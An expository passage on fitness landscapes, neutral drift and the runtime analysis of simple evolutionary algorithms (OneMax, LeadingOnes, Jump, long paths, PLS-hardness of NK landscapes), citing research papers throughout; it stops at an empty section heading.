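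In *Effects of neutral selection on the evolution of molecular species*, Newman and Engelhardt cite calculations in which the number of structures grows with length $L$ roughly as $2.35^L$, while the number of sequences is $4^L$. At 30 bases, there are about $10^{11}$ structures and $10^{18}$ sequences, an average of over eight million sequences per structure.

Peter Schuster and colleagues found in 1994 that sequences are shared very unevenly among structures, with relatively few common structures and many rare ones. Sequences with the same common structure form networks that extend throughout sequence space. Any sequence can reach one with any given common structure in far fewer mutations than it has bases. According to *Adaptive multiscapes*, such networks typically extend across the space once sequences have, on average, as few as one neutral neighbour.

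### Drifting to an improvement

A landscape of three-digit binary strings is enough to show how drift can help. Suppose 111 scores 2, three other strings score 1, and the remaining four score 0.

| String | Score | Equal neighbours | Better neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 100 | none |
| 100 | 1 | 000, 110 | none |
| 110 | 1 | 100 | 111 |
| 111 | 2 | none | none |
| 010, 001, 101, 011 | 0 | (not needed) | (not needed) |

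A search that starts at 000 and accepts only improvements stays there. One that also accepts ties can drift to 100 and 110, then step up to 111. If it flips one random digit per trial, it reaches 111 in 18 trials on average.

Drift helps here because of epistasis. Changing the third digit is harmful at 000 and 100 but beneficial at 110. Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011) call mutations conditionally neutral if they have no effect where they arise but may alter the effects of later ones. If neutral changes never altered the effects of other changes, drift would never make new improvements available.

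### Long flat periods and sudden gains

A search that drifts between improvements produces a score curve with long flat stretches and sudden jumps. Suppose 100 digits form ten blocks of ten, and the score is the number of blocks that contain only ones, a version of the Royal Road function. A search that accepts only improvements usually stops at once, because no flip completes a block unless nine of its digits are already ones. If the search also accepts ties, the digits in unfinished blocks drift until a block is complete by chance. With one random flip per trial, the first block takes about 1,200 trials and the last takes about 12,000 more, because only one block is then left to complete.

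Newman and Engelhardt found the same lengthening of flat periods in simulated populations and attribute it to the shrinking number of fitter genotypes. During these periods, the populations' average fitness was slightly below that of the dominant genotype because harmful mutants kept arising.

*Smoothness within ruggedness* (Huynen, Stadler and Fontana, 1996) describes how a population on an RNA network splits into independently drifting subpopulations during a flat period. This requires a mutation rate between two thresholds. Above the lower threshold, the population no longer keeps any particular sequence, and above the higher one it also loses the structure. Between the two, it can search a vast range of sequences while most of its members keep the same structure, so its success depends much less on the starting sequence.

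A population has to search much of a neutral network before it finds a rare exit, an obstacle that van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999), in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, call an entropy barrier. They calculate that crossing an entropy barrier is orders of magnitude faster than crossing a valley of less fit genotypes, so a stuck population will most likely escape along a neutral path if one exists. The fitnesses along the path don't have to be exactly equal. In their model, mutation makes the population drift off a peak that is only slightly higher than its surroundings, as if there were no peak.

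### What sets the waiting time

The wait depends on the size of the network and the number of exits. Suppose a search flips one random digit of an $L$-digit string per trial and accepts ties. Its network contains $S$ strings and has $E$ single-flip links to fitter strings. If the search spreads quickly over the network, the average wait is about

$$\frac{SL}{E} \text{ trials}$$

Leaving a network of 1,000 strings, each 100 digits long, with five exits takes 20,000 trials on average. A network ten times as large takes no longer to leave if it also has ten times as many exits.

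The average number of trials also depends on the network's shape. The three-digit example is a chain with its exit at one end. Starting from the other end, the search takes 18 trials on average, while the formula gives 9. The search takes longer because it keeps drifting backwards, and the exact average for a chain of $S$ strings is $LS(S+1)/2$. A chain of 100 strings of 100 digits therefore takes an average of 505,000 trials, compared with the formula's 10,000.

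In a living population, more mutation shortens the wait, but only up to the point where harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection removes them. A larger population produces more mutants, but it does not drift any faster because each neutral mutation is less likely to take over. The probability is $1/M$ in a population of $M$ individuals, as Nichol and colleagues note. If mutations are rare, $M$ is 10,000, and half of a genotype's 100 neighbours are neutral, the population produces about 20,000 mutants between one neutral move and the next, or 200 copies of each neighbour. Doubling the population would double the number of copies.

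A larger population helps more when mutations are common enough that it contains many genotypes at once, because its subpopulations then test different neighbours. The calculation for rare mutations is also only approximate. Draghi and colleagues point out that the standard formula for the speed of neutral change may not hold for conditionally neutral mutations.

### NK landscapes with ties

The ordinary NK model has no ties because its contributions are continuous random numbers. Two variants add ties. In the NKp model, each contribution is zero with probability $p$. In the NKq model, each contribution takes one of $q$ equally spaced values, so neutrality is greatest at $q = 2$. Newman and Engelhardt introduced NKq with different notation. At $K = 4$, a flip typically replaces five contributions. When it does, about 35% of flips from a random string are neutral in NKp with $p = 0.9$, and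 about 25% in NKq with $q = 2$.

The effect on the number of peaks depends on whether we count strings that tie with a neighbour. On a house-of-cards landscape with $N = 20$ and no ties, 4.8% of strings are peaks. If each contribution is 0 or 1 instead, 3.1% of strings are fitter than all their neighbours, and another 4.2% have no fitter neighbour but at least one equally fit. A strict climber therefore gets stuck at more strings (7.3%) than it would without ties, while a climber that accepts ties can leave some of them.

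Newman and Engelhardt found that, on landscapes with $N = 20$ and $K = 4$, climbers that accept ties reached higher fitness when $q$ was smaller. Their explanation is that a climber can keep rising while it is on networks that extend across the whole space, but gets confined once it enters a smaller one. Consistent with this, the fitness reached followed the fitness of the highest extended network.

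But a smaller $q$ also spreads the contributions more widely, which raises the peaks even without drift. At $K = 0$, where every climb reaches the top, the peak averages 0.75 with $q = 2$ and 0.67 with continuous contributions. The comparison therefore probably overstates the benefit of neutrality. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) reports that studies of neutral NK variants agree that neutrality affects search and that the usual measures of ruggedness do not detect neutrality, but disagree about how it changes the landscape.

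### Why redundancy can make a landscape navigable

Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert ran a cleaner test in 2022 by allowing or forbidding neutral moves on the same kind of landscape, using structures of natural RNAs between 20 and 40 bases long. They gave the target structure a fitness of 1 and every other structure a random lower value, then searched for a path to the target along which fitness never fell. Such a path nearly always existed when neutral moves were allowed. Without them, it existed in between 27% and 63% of cases, depending on RNA length. When fitness instead depended on similarity to the target, forbidding neutral moves made little difference, because similar sequences tend to have similar structures.

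They also varied the conditions in smaller models of RNA and protein folding:

- Randomly reassigning structures to sequences broke up the neutral networks. For RNAs of 12 bases, the share of pairs joined by such a path fell from over 60% to 38%, and in one protein model it fell to zero.
- Allowing only some sites to mutate sharply reduced the share, because it removed ways round the valleys.
- In two protein models where few sequences folded into a definite shape, at most 1.3% of pairs had a path.

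A population may fail to find a path that exists. With random fitnesses, simulated populations of 100 reached the target by such a path about 30% of the time at 20 bases and hardly ever at 40, although many of the longer runs hit a computing limit. Success also depends on the base-pairing rules. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* compares ten possible sets of rules, and only three, including the natural one, let more than 80% of populations reach the highest fitness on average.

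Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, show more precisely why redundancy helps. Suppose a neutral network borders on $e$ different structures, and each structure has a random fitness. By the same argument as for single strings on a house-of-cards landscape, the chance that the network is a peak is

$$\frac{1}{e+1}$$

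A network bordering on $e$ other structures has a $1/(e+1)$ chance of being a peak, which is 1 in 3 for two bordering structures and 1 in 100 for 99. The network's size doesn't affect this chance directly, but large networks usually border on more structures, so most sequences belong to networks that are unlikely to be peaks. When a well-connected network is a peak, it also tends to be a high one, because its fitness exceeds that of many others. If fitnesses are uniform between 0 and 1, its average height is $(e+1)/(e+2)$.

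Srivastava and colleagues confirmed that neutrality isn't enough by itself. They compared two artificial maps with the same network sizes, but in one map each network had fewer different neighbours. That map had more peaks, and a larger share of its genotypes were on peaks.

The genetic code provides a similar test with real proteins, because it determines which amino acids a single DNA mutation can exchange. *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability* reports what happens to measured protein landscapes when the 20 amino acids swap places in the code. The protein GB1 has 115 peaks under the standard code. Under 100,000 rearranged codes it has between 97 and 478, with a median of 231, and only 0.037% of those codes give as few peaks as the standard one. (The study first estimated fitnesses with a statistical model, so these counts aren't comparable with the 182 peaks given earlier.)

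More robust codes, in which more mutations preserve the chemical properties of amino acids, tended to give fewer peaks, but the correlation for GB1 was weak, at −0.14. The standard code was also much less exceptional for some other proteins. For DHFR, about a fifth of the rearranged codes did at least as well. Fewer peaks did not always lead to higher fitness. On the DHFR landscape, greedy walks ended at slightly lower fitness on average under the more robust codes.

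### Neutral changes in software

Many random changes to a program have no effect on its test results. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) tested this on 22 programs in *Software Mutational Robustness*. They copied, deleted or swapped random statements or machine instructions, only in code that the tests ran. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. They counted variants that compiled to the same code only once, which removed many trivial changes.

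Weak tests explain part of this. When a sorting program only had to compile and run without crashing, 84.8% of changes to it were neutral. But four sorting programs whose tests ran every instruction still averaged 26.7% neutral changes. The team also inspected 35 neutral variants of one of these programs by hand, and all of them sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that didn't matter, and six did redundant work.

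These neutral changes can also accumulate. Schulte and colleagues repeatedly changed a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions, discarding every version that failed a test, and reached working versions 250 changes away from the original. The share of neutral changes rose as they did this, even when the researchers didn't let the program grow. When 36.8% of changes are neutral, a search needs fewer than three attempts on average to find one, so it can move around easily while its score stays the same.

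To test whether drift finds anything useful, the team planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 neutral variants of each, leaving out the test that would reveal the bug. In eight programs, at least one variant passed the omitted test. Drift can therefore reach real repairs, but the score used during the search couldn't identify them. It also would have missed damage to anything the tests didn't check.

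### When drift does not help

Drift is of little use on a plateau with no exits nearby. If a string of 100 binary digits scores 1 when they are all ones and 0 otherwise, every other string belongs to one neutral network. A drifting search then needs around $10^{30}$ trials, no better than random guessing, because the score stays at 0 however close the string gets to all ones. The pass-or-fail evaluator mentioned earlier can create the same problem.

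Neutral neighbours also use up trials. If 90 of a string's 100 neighbours are neutral, at most ten can be improvements. Schulte and colleagues cite a population model in which robustness to mutation can speed up or slow down adaptation, depending on the population size, the mutation rate and the landscape. They also cite experiments with evolving robot controllers in which neutral drift brought no measurable benefit.

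A search can benefit from neutral networks only if it accepts moves that leave fitness unchanged. The (1+1) EA, a simple evolutionary algorithm, accepts them. It keeps one candidate and flips each digit with a small probability.

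## Expected search times on OneMax, LeadingOnes and Jump

The (1+1) EA is simple enough that mathematicians can prove how long it takes, on average, to find the best string. They call this work runtime analysis, and they count time in evaluations because scoring a candidate is usually the slowest part of a search. Lehre (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Design*, defines the running time as the number of evaluations until the search first tests an optimal string. Most theorems describe how quickly the average running time grows with the string length $n$.

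All the times below are for a mutation rate of $1/n$, the probability that each digit flips, independently of the others. With $n = 100$, about 37% of offspring are exact copies of the parent, 37% differ from it in one digit, 18% in two, and 8% in three or more. Any set of digits can flip together, so a single mutation can produce any string, although strings that differ from the parent in many digits are extremely unlikely.

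### Three test functions

OneMax scores a string by its number of ones. Each digit contributes separately, so the search can correct the digits in any order.

LeadingOnes counts only the ones before the first zero, so a correct digit adds nothing to the score until every digit to its left is correct. Frahnow and Kötzing (2018), in *Ring Migration Topology Helps Bypassing Local Optima*, describe OneMax as a model of independent problems that a search can solve at the same time. LeadingOnes models problems that a search has to solve one after another, usually in an unknown order.

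Jump is OneMax with a valley of low scores just before the optimum. *An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Bambury, Bultel and Doerr, 2022) uses a version in which a string with more than $n-k$ ones scores the negative of its number of ones, unless it is all ones. The table shows some scores for $n = 10$ and $k = 3$.

| String | OneMax | LeadingOnes | Jump |
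|---|---|---|---|
| 0111111000 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1110110110 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 1111111101 | 9 | 8 | −9 |
| 1111111111 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The string of all ones is the optimum of all three functions. On OneMax and LeadingOnes, every other string has a better neighbour. On Jump, every string with exactly $n-k$ ones is a local optimum if $k$ is at least 2.

### OneMax and the fitness-level method

Ingo Wegener's fitness-level method sorts strings into levels by score and adds up the average time the search spends on each level. Doerr and Kötzing (2021) set it out in *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy*. The (1+1) EA never accepts a lower score, so it visits each level at most once. If every string on level $i$ has a chance of at least $p_i$ of producing a better offspring, the search spends at most $1/p_i$ trials there on average. The average total search time is at most the sum of $1/p_i$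 over all levels below the top.

On OneMax, level $i$ contains the strings with $i$ ones and $n-i$ zeros. A mutation improves such a string if it flips one zero and nothing else. For any particular zero, the chance of this is $\frac{1}{n}(1-\frac{1}{n})^{n-1}$, which is at least $\frac{1}{en}$, where $e \approx 2.718$. With $n-i$ zeros to choose from, $p_i$ is at least $\frac{n-i}{en}$, and so

$$E[T] \leq \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{en}{n-i} = en\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

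The sum in brackets is about $\ln n + 0.58$, so the bound grows in proportion to $n \log n$. For $n = 100$ it is about 1,410 evaluations. The search slows because fewer zeros remain to be flipped. By this bound, going from no ones to 50 takes under 190 evaluations, while flipping the last ten zeros takes almost 800, including 272 for the final one.

The bound is too high for two reasons. It assumes that the search starts from a string of zeros, but a random string already has about 50 ones, which lowers the bound to about 1,220. It also assumes that the search visits every level, but a single mutation can correct two digits and skip a level. A more precise formula that Doerr and Kötzing quote gives about 1,070. Neither correction changes the main term, $en \ln n$, so the simple method gives the correct growth rate.

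### LeadingOnes and gains in sequence

On LeadingOnes, a string on level $i$ starts with $i$ ones followed by a zero. The only way to improve it is to flip that zero and leave the $i$ ones before it alone, which happens with probability $\frac{1}{n}(1-\frac{1}{n})^i$. For $n = 100$, the average wait rises from 100 trials at level 0 to 270 at level 99, because the search has more ones to preserve. On OneMax, the average wait reaches 270 trials only when a single zero remains.

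The search skips half of the levels. Digits to the right of the first zero have had no effect on any score so far, so each of them is still a one with probability 1/2. When the search finally corrects the first zero, the next digit is already correct half the time. The total is therefore half the sum of the waits:

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{n}{(1-\frac{1}{n})^i} \approx \frac{e-1}{2}\,n^2 \approx 0.86\,n^2$$

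For $n = 100$, the (1+1) EA takes about 8,570 evaluations on average to solve LeadingOnes, eight times as many as for OneMax. Günter Rudolph proposed LeadingOnes in 1997. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (Doerr and Kelley, 2023) describes it as the first counterexample to a 1992 claim that the (1+1) EA solves every single-peaked problem in time of order $n \log n$.

The levels of LeadingOnes are also large neutral networks. Level 10 contains $2^{89}$ strings when $n = 100$, but its size doesn't slow the search, because every string in it has a better neighbour.

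### Jump and gains that need several changes at once

On Jump with $n = 100$ and $k = 3$, the search climbs as it would on OneMax until it has 97 ones, which takes roughly 600 evaluations. Strings with 98 or 99 ones score worse than anything it has accepted, so it can improve only by flipping the three remaining zeros and no other digit. The chance of such a mutation is

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^k \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-k}$$

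so the average wait is about 2.65 million evaluations for $k = 3$. For $k = 5$ it is about 26 billion. Each extra digit in the valley multiplies the wait by almost $n$, and for a fixed $k$ of 2 or more the running time is of order $n^k$. The search can still drift in the meantime by swapping a one and a zero, but this gets it no closer, because every string with 97 ones is equally far from the optimum.

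A search that flips exactly one digit per trial would never cross the valley in Jump. On the other two functions it would be faster than the (1+1) EA, taking about 450 evaluations on OneMax and 5,000 on LeadingOnes. Mutations that flip several digits therefore slow an easy climb somewhat, but they let the search eventually leave a local optimum. Larger mutations and other methods can shorten the crossing considerably.

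### The three functions compared

Uniform random sampling needs $2^n$ draws on average to find a single target string, whatever the fitness function. The table gives the times for $n = 100$. The OneMax figure is the fitness-level bound, and the Jump figures include only the time to cross the gap, which is nearly all of the total.

| Search | Evaluations | At 1,000 evaluations a second | Effect of doubling $n$ |
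|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | 1,410 | 1.4 seconds | × 2.3 |
| LeadingOnes | 8,570 | 8.6 seconds | × 4 |
| Jump, $k = 3$ | 2.65 million | 44 minutes | × 8 |
| Jump, $k = 5$ | 26 billion | 10 months | × 32 |
| Random sampling | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $4 \times 10^{19}$ years | × $10^{30}$ |

Small gains accumulate when each one raises the score on its own. On OneMax, correcting the last three digits takes about 500 evaluations, because the search corrects one, keeps it, and then works on the next, so the three waits add up. On Jump, the same three digits have to change together, so their probabilities multiply and the wait is over 5,000 times as long. Having to make the gains in a fixed order slows the search much less.

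The fitness-level method also shows that, in general, a climb is fast if there are few levels and the chance of leaving each one is not too small. A search with at most 100 levels to climb and at least a 1 in 270 chance of leaving each needs at most 27,000 evaluations on average. Without a limit on the number of levels, the climb could be extremely long, like those described earlier.

A wide enough valley makes the (1+1) EA slower than random sampling. For $n = 100$ this happens at $k = 15$, where crossing the valley takes about $2.4 \times 10^{30}$ evaluations. The search quickly climbs to 85 ones, and from there each mutation is less likely to hit the optimum than a random sample is.

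Individual runs vary around these averages, much more on Jump than on LeadingOnes. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (Doerr, 2019) gives the full distribution of the LeadingOnes time. For $n = 100$, its standard deviation is about 1,540 evaluations, or 18% of the average. The time is a sum of about 50 separate waits, so long and short waits largely cancel out. Crossing the Jump valley is a single wait, so its length is far less predictable. About one run in 20 takes more than three times the average, or eight million evaluations for $k = 3$.

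### Valleys with more ways across, and plateaus

Jump is an extreme case because only one string scores higher than the local optimum. Bambury and colleagues suspect that escaping real local optima seldom requires such a perfect jump, so they define a more general function with a valley of width $\delta$ that starts $k$ digits from the optimum. Above the valley, the score is again the number of ones. The search can cross the valley by flipping any $\delta$ of its $k$ zeros to ones, so there are $\binom{k}{\delta}$ ways across.

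With $n = 100$, $k = 10$ and $\delta = 3$, the valley consists of the strings with 91 or 92 ones. A search at 90 ones can cross it by flipping any three of the ten zeros. There are 120 ways to do so, and the wait falls from 2.65 million evaluations to about 21,000. The difficulty of crossing a valley therefore depends on how many better strings lie on the other side as well as on the valley's width.

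Another variant replaces the valley with level ground. Antipov and Doerr (2018), in *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateaus*, give every string in the valley the same score as the local optima, $n-k$. The search can then drift towards the optimum without losing anything. For a fixed $k$ of 2 or more and large $n$, they prove that the running time is approximately

$$\frac{n^k}{k!\,\Pr[1 \leq \alpha \leq k]}$$

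where $\alpha$ is the number of digits that a mutation flips. Here $n^k/k!$ is roughly the number of strings on the plateau. The rest of the formula is the average wait for a mutation that flips between one and $k$ digits.

For $n = 100$ this gives about 270,000 evaluations for $k = 3$ and 130 million for $k = 5$. Removing the valley makes the search about 10 times as fast for $k = 3$ and about 200 times as fast for $k = 5$, but search with the plateau is still much slower than on OneMax. Most of the difficulty for $k = 3$ comes from the missing guidance, since the same three digits take only about 500 evaluations when the score rewards each one. Drift tends to lose the progress it makes, because only about 1% of mutations from a string with 97 ones lead to one with 98, while about 37% of mutations from there lead back to 97.

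The all-or-nothing score from the discussion of neutral networks is known as Needle. Doerr (2021) reports in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* that the (1+1) EA takes about $2^n/(1-1/e)$ evaluations on Needle. For $n = 100$, that is $2 \times 10^{30}$. This is worse than random sampling because 37% of the offspring are copies of strings the search has just tested.

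Between these extremes, Doerr and Kelley analyse a version of LeadingOnes that counts complete blocks of $\ell$ ones from the left. Their method gives the following averages for $n = 100$:

| Digits per block | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| 1 (LeadingOnes) | 8,570 |
| 5 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 200,000 |
| 20 | 47 million |
| 100 (Needle) | $2 \times 10^{30}$ |

A search is still practical when the score rewards progress only after each block of five digits. But the time to complete a block roughly doubles with each digit added to it, so longer blocks soon take too long.

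### What the benchmarks leave out

The running times above assume exact scores. In a common model of noise, a random digit sometimes flips before the evaluation, so the search receives the score of a slightly different string. Near the top of OneMax, harmful mutations are much more common than helpful ones, so even occasional errors can undo progress faster than the search makes it. The (1+1) EA can still solve OneMax in polynomial time if the noise rate is at most of order $(\log n)/n$. On LeadingOnes the limit is only of order $(\log n)/n^2$, because a single wrong digit near the start can remove almost the whole score.

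Those limits apply to searches that re-evaluate the parent at every comparison. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) shows that this precaution can do great harm. It proves that a search can solve LeadingOnes in time of order $n^2$, even at a constant noise rate, if it evaluates each string once and keeps the result. With single-digit mutations, $n = 100$ and errors in 10% of evaluations, the bound on that time is about 13,600. When noise inflates a LeadingOnes score, it usually does so by making the first zero read as a one. The search can then make the score correct by flipping that zero, which is no harder than an ordinary improvement.

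Testing several offspring per step also helps. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) proves that a number of offspring proportional to $\log n$ is enough to solve OneMax about as fast as without noise, even at constant noise rates. In the experiments in *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (Ivanova, Antipov and Doerr, 2023), about ten offspring per step worked well for strings of 1,024 digits.

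Real problems also differ from the benchmarks in that their structure is usually unknown, so the user can't tell which function a problem resembles. Hiding the target string or shuffling the order of the digits makes no difference to the (1+1) EA, since it treats all positions and both digits alike. But a run on Jump with $k = 3$ looks just like a run on OneMax until it reaches 97 ones, so a user who sees fast early progress can't rule out a valley later.

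Real problems can also contain forks, which none of the three functions has. Frahnow and Kötzing study a function with two special strings, both the same distance from the string of all ones. One is the optimum and the other is a trap with a slightly lower score. The (1+1) EA has an even chance of reaching the trap first, and getting out requires changing twice as many digits at once as getting in did. If a problem has ten such forks in a row, about one run in a thousand avoids every trap.

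Finally, real scores don't rise in equal steps. This has a limited effect, because the (1+1) EA only checks whether the offspring scores at least as well as its parent. Droste, Jansen and Wegener prove in *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm* that the order $n \log n$ bound holds for every linear function, where each digit has its own fixed weight. Interactions between digits matter more. In the measured DHFR landscape, some climbs end on low peaks and others on high ones, whereas on Jump all the local optima have the same score and are equally far from the top. A real score can also mix digits that help separately with groups that help only when complete, and a single hard group can then take up nearly all of the search time.

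## Climbs that never get stuck and still take too long

A climb can take impossibly long even if the landscape has a single peak and every other position has an improving neighbour. Each step must raise the score, so a climb can't have more steps than there are different scores, but strings of $n$ binary digits can have up to $2^n$ different scores. Jeffrey Horn, David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb published the first "long path problems" of this kind for evolutionary algorithms in 1994.

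### Building a long path by hand

The construction starts with a path of two one-digit strings, 0 and then 1. To add two digits, we write out the path with 00 in front of each string, then write it out backwards with 11 in front, and join the halves with one string that starts with 01. This gives 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. Repeating the procedure gives eleven strings:

00000, 00001, 00011, 00111, 00110, 01110, 11110, 11111, 11011, 11001, 11000

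Each string on the path differs from the next in one digit and scores one point less. Strings that aren't next to each other on the path differ in at least two digits, so a single flip can't skip ahead. Strings off the path score less than any string on it, and their scores rise with the number of zeros, which guides the search towards 00000. Only 11000 has no better neighbour. A climb from 00000 takes ten steps to reach 11000, although the two strings differ in only two digits.

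Each extra pair of digits roughly doubles the path. *On the Effect of Connectedness for Biobjective Multiple and Long Path Problems* (2012) gives its length as $3 \cdot 2^{(n-1)/2} - 1$ strings, or about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ for $n = 101$. A different starting point doesn't usually help, because the zeros lead back to the start of the path. According to *Memetic Algorithms* (2011), local search needs exponential time even on average over all starting points.

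A path can pass through every string, as in 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. But the first and last strings of this path are neighbours, and only a climber that always takes the smallest gain follows the whole route. Victor Klee and George Minty used the same doubling idea in the 1970s to show that a standard method for linear programming can visit all $2^n$ corners of a cube.

The (1+1) EA can take shortcuts on the 101-digit path because it sometimes flips two digits at once. Flipping the first two digits takes the search from the first string to the last, and the average wait for that mutation is about 27,000 evaluations. Similar shortcuts exist all along the path, and the search needs at most 50 of them, so it finishes within about 1.4 million evaluations on average. Günter Rudolph proved that the algorithm's time on these paths is at most of order $n^3$.

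If each round adds $k$ digits instead of two, every shortcut requires at least $k$ digits to flip at once. According to *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014), Droste and colleagues proved that the (1+1) EA takes exponential time when $k = \sqrt{n-1}$. For $n = 10{,}001$, that path has about $10^{32}$ strings, and a shortcut requires at least 100 particular digits to flip together.

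Paths like these are possible only when the score can take a huge number of values. If a single-peaked score can take only a few hundred, the fitness-level bound given earlier rules out such long searches.

### One peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis

On the five-digit path, 00000 and 11000 both score higher than 10000 and 01000, which is reciprocal sign epistasis. If a landscape has no such epistasis, every string has a direct uphill path to the peak, one that corrects each wrong digit exactly once. This is because fixing the digits that already match the peak leaves a smaller landscape that still has a single peak, so the string must have a better neighbour that is one digit closer. The same argument applies after each step.

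Many climbing rules can miss this direct path. Sewall Wright wrote in 1932 that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", and biologists generally accepted this. The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev challenged this view in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019). He described "hard" landscapes, where reaching even a local peak takes an infeasible amount of time. Some of these landscapes have no reciprocal sign epistasis.

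Steepest ascent fails particularly badly on an example from Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2025), in *Greed is slow on sparse graphs of oriented valued constraints*. The string consists of blocks of six digits, and the last digit of each block determines whether the first digit of the next block should be 0 or 1. Steepest ascent takes the first block from 000000 to 111110 in seven steps:

1. It sets digits 1, 2 and 3 to 1, then digit 6. This changes the best setting of the next block, so the rest of the string starts to climb.
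2. Setting digit 4 would also help, but the gain is smaller than any gain available in the later blocks. Steepest ascent therefore finishes climbing the rest of the string first.
3. It sets digits 4 and 5 to 1 and digit 6 back to 0. The rest of the string now has to climb all the way back.

Each block therefore makes the rest of the string climb twice. If $T_m$ is the number of steps for $m$ blocks, then $T_m = 7 + 2T_{m-1}$, which gives $T_m = 7(2^m - 1)$. With 50 blocks, or 300 digits, that is about $7.9 \times 10^{15}$ steps. The start and the peak differ in only five digits, and setting digits 4 and 5 before digit 6 reaches the peak in five steps.

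A climber that chooses randomly among improvements needs at most about 79,000 steps on average on the same landscape. The first digit of the first block has one better value regardless of the other digits, so the climber soon sets it correctly and never changes it again. The next digits then have a fixed better value too, and so on down the string. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, prove that random ascent, simulated annealing (which also accepts some losses) and several other methods are fast whenever the digits can be settled in such an order.

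Random ascent is too slow on other landscapes. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* applies a 2006 theorem by Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó to evolution. It shows that, on some landscapes without reciprocal sign epistasis, a random climb from a random start almost certainly takes at least $e^{cn^{1/3}}$ steps, where $n$ is the number of digits and $c$ is some positive constant. This bound grows slowly at first. If $c$ were 1, it would be about 22,000 steps for 1,000 digits but over $10^{43}$ for a million.

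### When finding any peak is hard

Computer scientists use a class of problems called PLS, for "polynomial local search", to describe how hard it is to find a local optimum. A problem belongs to PLS if there are fast procedures for producing a first candidate, scoring any candidate, and either finding a better neighbour or confirming that there is none. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Each step of the climb is therefore fast, but the number of steps may grow exponentially with the problem's size.

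The hardest problems in PLS are called PLS-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper proves that finding a local peak of a general NK landscape is PLS-complete for $K \geq 2$. The proof starts from a PLS-complete problem in which each weighted condition concerns two digits, and the score is the total weight of the satisfied conditions. Each condition gets its own site in an NK landscape, with the two digits as that site's partners. The site contributes the condition's weight if the condition holds, plus one point if the site itself is 1. Once all these extra sites are 1, flipping any other digit raises the NK score exactly when it raises the original score. For $K \leq 1$, a fast method can find even the global peak.

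As a result, on some NK landscapes with $K = 2$, every uphill path from certain starting points has exponentially many steps, so no way of choosing among improvements can avoid a long climb. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. If PLS-complete problems are also as hard as most computer scientists believe, no fast process can find a local peak on every such landscape, even one that uses large populations, recombination or neutral drift.

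A search that uses only scores, with no information about how the sites interact, faces a limit that requires no such assumption. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* cites a proof by Zhang that finding a local optimum of an arbitrary function takes on the order of $2^{n/2}\sqrt{n}$ evaluations, or roughly $10^{16}$ for $n = 100$. Sampling random strings and climbing from the best one comes close to this limit. For $n = 100$, after $2^{50}$ random draws, only about $2^{50}$ strings are likely to score higher than the best one drawn, and the climb can visit each of them at most once.

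### Which patterns of interaction keep climbs short

A climb can be long even when interactions are sparse. In the steepest-ascent example, no digit interacts with more than three others. If each digit interacts with at most two, however, every climb takes at most on the order of $n^2$ steps.

In *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents*, Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2026) summarise what is known for different patterns of interaction, each drawn as a graph with a line between every two sites that interact. The table gives the worst-case number of steps for each pattern, and the last column gives the length of the shortest uphill path from the worst starting point. Treedepth measures how far a graph is from a star, in which one central site interacts with all the others, and pathwidth measures how far it is from a chain.

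| Pattern of interactions | Longest climb | Steepest ascent | Shortest climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $n$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Star | order $n^2$ | $2(n-1)$ | $n$ |
| Tree (no loops) | $n(n+1)/2$ | order $n^2$ | $n$ |
| Treedepth up to 3 | exponential | at least order $n^2$ | at most $3n-1$ |
| Pathwidth up to 2 | exponential | exponential | unknown |
| Pathwidth up to 3 | exponential | exponential | exponential |

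Trees are the most general interaction pattern in the table that keeps every climb short. This guarantee holds only when each site has two versions. With three or more, as in DNA, climbs can be exponentially long even when the interactions form a simple chain.

One extra site can turn an easy landscape into one with an extremely long climb. Cohen and colleagues connect many separate pairs of sites to one central site, like the blades of a windmill. Every climb is short if the centre is fixed, but if it can change, a landscape with 101 sites has an uphill path of about 336 million steps, because the outer sites repeatedly switch the centre on and off. Steepest ascent from the same starting point reaches the peak in one step.

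Cohen and colleagues conjecture that a short uphill path always exists if treedepth stays below a fixed limit as the number of sites grows. *Local search for valued constraint satisfaction parameterized by treedepth* (2024) mentions an earlier claim to have proved something stronger, but now presents the existence of short paths as a conjecture.

A problem can be easy to solve even when climbing is slow. When pathwidth is limited, a method that works through the interactions one part at a time can find the global peak quickly.

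### When each gain undoes others

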